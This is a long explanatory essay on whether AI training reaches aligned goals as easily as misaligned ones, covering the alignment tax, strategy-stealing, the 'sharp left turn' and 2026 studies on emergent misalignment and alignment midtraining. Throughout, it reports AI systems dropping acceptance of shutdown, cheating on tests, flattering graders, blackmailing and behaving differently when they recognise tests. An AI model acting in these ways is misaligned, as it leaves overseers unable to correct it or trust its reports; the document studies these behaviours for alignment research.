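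The loss of ability can be small. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models whose developers tried to improve their alignment during pretraining, the initial training on text, had average scores on tests of ability 2 to 4 percentage points lower than those of comparable models. Their factual knowledge and ability to follow instructions changed little.

These points measure something different from Yudkowsky's 5%. A model may lose some of its ability to translate because any new training overwrites it, in which case training the model to value paperclips might do the same damage. The loss would then come from changing a model's goal by current methods, not from acting on an aligned one. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare safety training with an equal amount of training toward some other goal.

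### What a handicap does in a race

Whether a small handicap matters depends on what the AI is competing for and with whom. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with human values that was 95% efficient would have no real disadvantage in colonizing galaxies or in a sudden intelligence explosion, and not much of one in a slower transition. Christiano agreed that a 5% loss would be regrettable but far from catastrophic. In his toy model, two projects race and the more productive one takes over the world. He thought such a race was the best case for an inefficient project that wants as much of the future as possible. One reason may be that a lucky project can win everything despite its handicap.

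In the model, each project's productivity varies at random according to a log-normal distribution, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. About two-thirds of projects would therefore be between half and twice as productive as a typical one. If the aligned project is typically r times as productive as its rival, its chance of winning is

*Φ(log₂ r / √2)*

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from the middle. Dividing by √2 takes account of the luck of both projects. Christiano gave the figure for a 5% handicap, and the other rows of the table extend his model.

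| Aligned project's typical productivity, compared with its rival | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 95% | 48% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 0.0001% | Practically zero |

A 5% handicap barely matters in this table because luck has a much larger effect. If productivity typically varied by 10% instead of by a factor of two, the same handicap would cut the aligned project's chance of winning to about 35%. Luck can also even out over a long race. If the outcome depended on average performance over 100 independent rounds, each with the original amount of luck, the aligned project would win about 30% of the time.

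A handicap also reduces a project's chance of winning by a larger fraction when it has more rivals. One of ten equal projects has a 10% chance of coming first. If it alone has a 5% handicap, its chance falls to about 8.9%, a loss of roughly a ninth. With a single rival, it would lose only about a twenty-fourth of its chance.

The model's biggest simplification may be treating productivity as fixed, when AI projects can use their progress to speed up further progress. If a 5% handicap slowed the aligned project's growth, its productivity would have doubled 19 times by the time its rival's had doubled 20 times, leaving it half as productive. If the deciding contest came then, with the same amount of luck as before, the aligned project would have a 24% chance of winning instead of 48%.

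Christiano guessed that a 5% handicap would cause an overall loss of perhaps tenths of a percent, and he hoped the world could avoid even this by coordinating a little. He worried more that people would misjudge the size of a handicap. He wrote that it is easy to make a sloppy argument that a safe approach is 10% as effective as an unsafe one when it is really 0.0001% as effective. He therefore thought researchers would do better to aim for a method whose efficiency approaches that of its rivals, unless that proved impossible.

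### Stealing the other side's strategy

The claim that gathering resources takes little knowledge of the final goal made misaligned AIs look more dangerous, but it is good news about aligned ones. If the squid AI can gather resources before it knows what squid eat, an AI that works for people can do the same before anyone has settled what a good future looks like.

Christiano (2019) turned this into a general principle in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from a proof that in certain two-player games where an extra move never hurts, such as Hex, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

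Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could, with the help of AI systems, use an analogous strategy to gain similar influence. That influence has to be flexible, so that people can later use it for whatever they decide they want. For example, if the squid AI makes a fortune by designing better steel, an AI working for the mill's owners should be able to make one too, and the owners can decide later how to spend it.

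If the assumption holds, aligned AIs don't have to win a race outright. Suppose that people and their AIs start with 90% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI has the other 10%. If both sides use equally good strategies, people keep about 90%. If the handicap cuts their growth rate by 5%, they would still have 82% of the total after the misaligned AI's resources had doubled 20 times, but they would have less than 1% if it cut their growth rate in half.

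The assumption could fail because developers don't know how to build AIs that are as good at gaining flexible influence for people as other AIs are at pursuing their own ends. Some alignment researchers use the term to mean that a single AI is equally good at pursuing everything people might want it to. An AI might be excellent at raising a company's profits, which are easy to measure, but poor at keeping the company's owners in control of them. If AIs served easily measured goals better, people whose goals were hard to measure would fall behind.

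Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory and AI, objected that safety and competitiveness conflict. He argued that a corrigible AI respects what its user currently wants, and users make mistakes. They may not understand a subtle strategy, so they can't copy it, and they may stop an AI that tries to use it. An AI that respects their mistakes will do worse than one that plans expertly for its own goal, and there would be misaligned AIs to exploit that weakness.

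Christiano replied that the user would want something more like making money while staying in control of it, or gaining influence that would be useful later, and would leave the methods to the AI. He wasn't imagining a user who tells the AI to start a car company because cars are profitable. Dai wasn't satisfied, because Christiano's earlier writing had described AIs with much narrower tasks, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow wishes when arguing that an AI would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive.

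Christiano answered that the narrow tasks belonged to an intermediate step in training. The AI that people finally used would learn from an even smarter AI, which would know as much as any unaligned AI about what resources are worth having. The final AI would serve what users would want after reflection, even if they couldn't judge its strategy themselves. Several readers were still confused. One, riceissa, listed six ways a preference could be "short-term" and asked which Christiano meant.

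An AI that acts on what people would want after reflection has to predict the result of that reflection, which people can't easily check. If they check every step, they slow the AI down, and the handicap could be much larger than 5%. If they don't, they have to trust that the AI is acting on the right concept of what they want. Better tools for checking an AI's reasoning would make this tradeoff less severe but wouldn't remove it.

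People may also care less about the distant future than a misaligned AI does. If the mill's owners spend half their fortune on themselves while the squid AI reinvests all of its fortune, the squid AI's fortune will grow faster even though their strategies are equally good. Christiano thought this would give such AIs a one-time advantage. Dai pointed out that a one-time advantage could still deprive people of much of the future's potential value, if on reflection they would wish they had cared more about the future.

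A misaligned AI has other options that people can't simply copy. It could threaten to make a region uninhabitable, while an AI that works for people has to keep them alive, fed and safe during the contest. Making a city on dry land too toxic to live in doesn't set back the squid AI's goal. People might also give up their advantage voluntarily. Christiano worried that even if researchers understood how to align AIs, some people would hand their resources to an unaligned one because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

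## Whether training finds aligned goals harder to reach

An aligned goal could take up very little space in a model and still be hard for training to reach, just as a short address can be hard to guess. But training is more directed than blind guessing, because each update moves the model toward behavior that scores better. Whether aligned goals are harder to reach than misaligned ones depends on how often the changes that improve the score also move the model toward an aligned goal.

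### Why ability might outrun good values

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2022 that training reliably produces ability but not good values. He expects some AI to eventually master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without much specific training in them, just as people reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. He calls this leap a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the AI would lose the good behavior developers had trained into it.

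His main reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. He compares general ability to a well that a learning system can slide into from many directions. A system can become highly capable whatever its goal is, and nothing equally strong pulls that goal toward what people want. Becoming more capable may even undo earlier training. An AI that has learned to accept shutdown as a reflex may drop the reflex once it is clever enough to see that staying on would help it.

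Soares's central example is human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on more of their genes, and this produced hunger and a desire for sex. When people became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, but invented condoms and kept enjoying good food.

The analogy is weaker for language models in one respect. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them want it as such. A language model has a detailed concept of what people value before its developers start training it as an assistant, and turning that concept into a goal may take very little information. Developers can also look ahead and change the training when it goes wrong. Soares accepts that this foresight gives people a better chance than evolution had, but he doesn't think current proposals use it well enough. He also isn't reassured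 by models that answer moral questions well. Chimps follow human cues better than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think this would make a chimp with enhanced intelligence more willing to give up its hunger for the sake of genetic fitness.

Others who expect the same asymmetry add that even careless training teaches ability. Suppose the developers of the steel mill's AI want to teach it about furnaces but load shipping records by mistake. The AI will learn less about furnaces but will still learn something about shipping. If they want to teach it honesty but their graders prefer flattering reports, it will learn flattery, which is no substitute for honesty. Finding a way to cheat on a test may also make an AI cleverer, probably without making it kinder.

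Training might also penalize good values directly. An AI that cared about people might pause during a long series of math problems to consider whether this was the best use of its time, and would then score slightly worse than an AI that cared only about the answers. Developers don't know exactly how an aligned AI would behave, so they could mark it down for behavior they would approve of if they understood it better.

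After training, an AI tends to notice its mistakes about the world. Suppose the mill's AI has wrongly learned that a hotter furnace always makes stronger steel. Some beams crack, and because the AI wants strong beams, it looks for the error and corrects it. Suppose it has also picked up a slight desire for the managers to depend on it. This desire won't make any beams crack, and if the AI does notice it, it will decide whether to keep it using its existing values, which include the desire itself.

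The difference could grow quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training leaves the AI with false beliefs about 10% of the things that matter and bad values in 10% of the situations that matter. If it corrects half of its remaining false beliefs each month, then after five months it is wrong about only 0.3% of those things, but it still has bad values in 10% of those situations. An AI that wanted its developers to correct its values would be an exception. But the developers would first have to give it that desire and make it strong enough to outweigh its other desires.

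### Why values might be the easier part

Critics of this argument think good values should spread at least as well as ability, because recognizing a good outcome is much easier than bringing one about. People write constantly about what they value, so a model learns their values along with everything else. Young children similarly know what they want years before they are good at getting it.

The way developers train chatbots offers some support. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is often a language model with a small extra layer. If such a small addition is enough to predict people's preferences, the language model must already have learned most of what it takes to judge an answer.

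But the chatbot is separate from the reward model, and it can also raise its score by finding answers that the reward model overrates. The imaginary hospital system that avoided lawsuits by never operating had this problem. The critics' argument allows for this danger, which is greatest when a strong model searches without limits for high scores from a weaker one.

The critics also point out that in computation, checking a solution is often far easier than finding it, as with the all-zero hash. But the goal of maximizing contented beings has no exact test like the one for the hash. Some of what people value is probably easy to judge, and some is hard. Almost anyone can see that poisoning a river is bad, but few people could say whether a civilization run by AIs for a thousand years had gone well.

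An AI could handle hard cases cautiously, by avoiding any outcome it isn't sure is good. The same approach to uncertainty about the physical world would leave it achieving very little. Caution works when the AI knows it is unsure and has something safe to do instead. Caution wouldn't help with the AI's desire for the managers to depend on it, because the AI wants the wrong thing and isn't unsure about it.

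The two sides disagree about less than it first appears:

| Question | People who expect ability to outrun values | Their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Will a capable AI know what people value? | Yes | Yes |
| Will it be able to judge most outcomes? | Probably | Yes, and more easily than it can act |
| Will those judgments decide what it pursues? | Not by default | Probably, though how to ensure this is unclear |
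| Will good values last as it becomes more capable? | No, without new methods | Probably |

The real disagreement is about whether good values will last, but most of the critics' evidence is about knowledge and judgment, which the other side doesn't dispute. Barnett and Yudkowsky talked past each other about GPT-4 for much the same reason.

Experiments can test part of this by training a model to behave well or badly in one area and then checking how it behaves in others. If good values don't spread to other areas in weaker models, that would be a bad sign for stronger ones. Such experiments can't settle the dispute with Soares, though, because he predicts that good behavior will look robust until an AI becomes far more capable.

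### How bad behavior spreads

Researchers have studied the spread of bad behavior much more than the spread of good behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

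*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo et al., ICLR 2026) investigates why a model comes to behave badly in general when its training only required bad behaviour on one subject. Ordinary training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports made models misbehave broadly. To get a model that gave bad advice on one subject and otherwise behaved normally, Soligo and her colleagues had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects.

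They then compared the two kinds of model and found that general misalignment was more efficient and more stable. It reduced error on the training data more for a given size of change to the model, and small random disturbances raised that error less. One natural explanation is that a model already has a concept of a malicious adviser, and "be malicious" is a shorter instruction than "be malicious, but only about medicine".

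This evidence compares broad misbehavior with narrow misbehavior, so it doesn't show that misaligned goals are easier to reach than aligned ones. The same reasoning could even be encouraging, because if "be malicious" is easier to learn than "be malicious about medicine", "be good" may also be easier to learn than "be good about medicine".

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to train a model on bad advice without causing broad misbehavior. They trained one model on risky financial advice using 29 different schedules for changing the learning rate, the size of each update, over time. If narrow misbehavior were nearly as easy to reach as broad misbehavior, some of these runs might have reached it by chance. No schedule clearly improved the model's general behavior without also making it learn the financial advice less well. In most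 of their experiments, models that learned their bad advice better also behaved worse elsewhere.

Another of their results makes the spread of bad behavior harder to interpret. They trained models on either the most popular or the most unpopular answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both made the models misbehave more broadly, although the unpopular answers had a larger effect. The popular answers were presumably not malicious. Training on almost anything new may undo some of a model's earlier safety training, and that loss could explain part of the misbehavior that looks learned.

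To separate the two effects, researchers need to train a comparable model on harmless data of the same kind. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a benchmark that does this for eight kinds of misbehavior and also checks whether the model has just become less capable. The paper notes that most tests measure a model's safety at one moment, which mixes the effects of the new training with problems the model already had. It also says researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

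The spread has limits. Li and colleagues used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar 822 questions from real users were to the bad training data. Models misbehaved more on questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and how harmful the answers were. Rewriting the same content in another form, such as turning bad medical advice into computer code, also cut the rate of misaligned answers roughly in half.

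Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the popular idea that such a model has adopted an evil persona, a character it plays everywhere. When they simply told models to be evil, the harmful answers didn't consistently fade with distance from the training data. They also tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing patterns of internal activity associated with misalignment. Removing one found in that model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the corresponding pattern found in a model trained on insecure code increased them to 15.3%. There may therefore be several ways for a model to be misaligned, even if each spreads beyond its original subject.

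If good behavior also weakens as situations become less like the training data, Soares has more reason to worry, because a superintelligent AI would face situations very unlike anything in its training. But Li and colleagues tested only models that learned by copying example answers, and behavior learned through other training methods may carry over to new situations differently.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) provides evidence against a strong pull toward either good or bad behavior, at least for shallow changes in how a model answers questions. When the good and bad training examples were matched in length, researchers could push models back and forth between the two behaviors repeatedly. In earlier results, a few good examples had seemed to undo the effects of bad training almost immediately, which suggested that good behavior was much easier to restore than to lose. The good and bad examples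 in those results differed in length, and this explained most of the effect.

### How good behavior spreads

Most of these experiments used models that had already been through safety training, so they show how easily a model can lose good behavior. A fairer test of how easily a model can gain good behavior would start with one that simply tries to be helpful. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They trained a small model of 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half good responses to harmful requests.

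The researchers trained some versions of the model on many kinds of harmful request, and others only on requests involving harassment or only on requests for help with illegal acts. The narrowly trained versions still became safer in general, even on kinds of request that the researchers had carefully removed from their training. For example, the versions trained on harassment requests became safer on requests for help making weapons.

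Del Pinal and colleagues also varied the ethical theory behind the good responses, using versions of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, as well as a code that told the AI to be subordinate to humans. Each model came to express the outlook behind its training, but some outlooks generalized better than others. The outlook that worked best on requests like those in training wasn't always the best on unfamiliar ones. So the difficulty of reaching an aligned goal may depend on how developers describe it. However, the tests mostly checked whether models refused bad requests, and an AI with almost any goal could do that perfectly.

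OpenAI has tested the idea on a much larger scale. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic conversations meant to bring out 15 good traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits. A second model received the same amount of training, all of it the usual kind.

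The model trained on good traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests, with an average gain of 9 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. The 53 tests covered deception, cheating on tasks, mental health advice and many other topics, and other researchers had designed many of them.

In their clearest test of how far good behavior spreads, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model using only conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large improvement but still a poor score. Conversely, a model whose training left out health and science gave better answers about health.

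The rewards seem to have caused the improvement. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model didn't improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. Learning to behave better also didn't require giving up ability in this case. The model trained on good traits did at least as well as the other model on every test of ability they reported, and its score on a hard set of software engineering tasks rose from 23% to 31%.

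Part of the improvement came from the model refusing more often. It refused 24% of the requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13% for the other model, and its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. In cases where neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests. The model could also have learned to recognize tests and behave well in them. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 16 tests based on real user data. The model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was less than 4 points.

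They also tried to make the models behave badly. Instructions to act as a dangerous medical adviser lowered the ordinary model's average score on health tests by 0.25 and that of the model with good traits by only 0.12. Training the model with good traits on bad medical advice also did much less damage to its behavior outside medicine. On one general test of misalignment, its score fell by 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. The comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, so the advantage might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the good traits.

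These results are evidence that good behavior can spread the way bad behavior does. They provide less evidence about whether alignment is one simple property that a model either has or lacks. Across a range of OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.1, which is more than chance would produce but low enough that a model can easily do well on one test and badly on another. Recent models were still relatively weak on some traits, including accepting correction, which is one of the traits that matter most if an AI's goal turns out to be wrong.

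### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic's work on blackmail and similar behavior gives some idea of what makes good behavior spread beyond the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI could have done something unethical to further its goal but didn't. The examples closely resembled the tests, but the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When they then used examples in which the AI also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

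In both sets of examples, the AI took the right action. Many different goals would have led to that action, just as an AI looking for green arrows and an AI looking for exits would both get out of the maze. An explanation can rule out some of these goals, although an AI might learn to produce good explanations without being motivated by them.

In another set of examples, a person facing an ethical dilemma asked Claude for advice. These situations differed a lot from the tests, in which the AI itself faced the dilemma and could act on it. Yet the model improved as much with 3 million tokens of this advice (a token is a short piece of text) as it did with 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. It also behaved better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. If the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles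 more closely, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Anthropic sets out these principles in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues also combined their stories about admirable AIs with many documents about the constitution. In the best case, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still gave different answers when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can learn what character it is supposed to have without fully adopting it.

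*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that, in *Alignment Pretraining*, models behaved better after training on documents that described AIs as aligned and worse after training on documents that described AIs as misaligned. Both effects lasted through post-training. The researchers generated about a billion tokens of these documents for roughly $500. Many of the documents showed an AI in a situation much like one in the tests, so they may have taught the model the right answers as well as better values.

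Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating. They also worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and don't know whether the methods will work as well on more capable ones.

### When later training pulls the other way

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than any of these to comparing how easily a model learns two competing goals. Models chose which of five imaginary ships to send on a trading voyage. One possible goal was to maximize profit by choosing the cheapest suitable crew. The other was to follow a charter with seven rules, which usually meant paying more.

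Some models first read documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, and others read about dispatchers who maximized profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which both goals led to the same choice, so the examples gave no evidence about which goal was right. When the researchers tested the models on cases where the goals conflicted, they found that the documents had influenced which goal each model pursued. The charter models followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit models maximized profit 92% of the time.

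Baines and colleagues then repeated the training but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favor the opposite goal.

| Documents the model read | Follows that goal, no conflicting examples | Follows that goal, 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

A few examples overcame 190 million tokens of documents in both directions, but not equally. The profit model kept half of its original preference, while the charter model kept about a seventh. We would expect this if simple goals are easier to reach than complicated ones. What people value is far more complicated than seven rules about ships. But this result comes from only one pair of goals in an invented world, and a preference for cheap crews is not catastrophic.

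The change was also hard to notice in conversation, where the charter model that had seen conflicting examples praised the charter about as often as the one that hadn't. Developers who only talked to the two models would have thought they had the same goal.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether reading about a rule is enough to learn it. They had models read documents about all seven rules, then trained them on examples for only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. A second model improved only from 26% to 37%. The improvements were smaller when the documents described the two rules without giving examples of anyone following them. This matters for advanced AI because developers can't give examples of good behavior in every situation it might face.

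The charter had even less influence when models were trained with reinforcement learning instead of example answers. After training on cases where both goals earned the same reward, models that answered without reasoning first mostly chose profit, whichever documents they had read. When a charter model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word while narrowing down the ships, but then chose the profitable one.

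Anthropic, by contrast, found that the effects of its documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The results may differ because the later training rewarded different things. Anthropic used reinforcement learning meant to make the model harmless, which supported the goal in the documents. In the shipping experiment, the rewards favored neither goal, and the model drifted toward the simpler one. Baines and colleagues similarly conclude that documents help when later training clearly points the same way but can't make up for mistakes in that training. They note that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies.

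*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training a model on documents could protect it from later training that rewarded cheating. The researchers generated about 56,000 documents presenting such cheating as compatible with being a good AI, because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. They hoped the model could then learn to cheat without becoming bad in other ways, but the documents didn't protect it. Earlier work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had some success putting a similar message in the model's instructions during training, so the same idea can work or fail depending on how developers present it.

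Real training contains mistakes, and a model under pressure to score well may find more of them than its developers do. If 2% of examples can turn a model against a goal it learned from millions of words, an aligned goal could be easy to reach but hard to keep. The profit model lost half its preference, which suggests that misaligned goals may also be hard to keep. But people would accept only a few goals, so developers have to keep an aligned AI from drifting, while a misaligned AI that drifts will probably still be misaligned.

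Developers can at least measure how well good behavior carries over to situations they choose. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose describing what people want as a large collection of specific requirements, then training an AI on some and testing it on others. They work out how much testing would give rigorous evidence that the AI meets the requirements in the collection. As a rough guide, a standard statistical rule implies that if an AI meets all of 300 randomly drawn requirements, developers can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of the rest.

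The result covers only requirements like those in the collection, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want. The steel mill's developers could include thousands of requirements about suppliers, furnaces and accounts. But they couldn't safely run a real test of what the AI would do once nobody could stop it, and a simulated test would be informative only if the AI didn't recognize it as a simulation.
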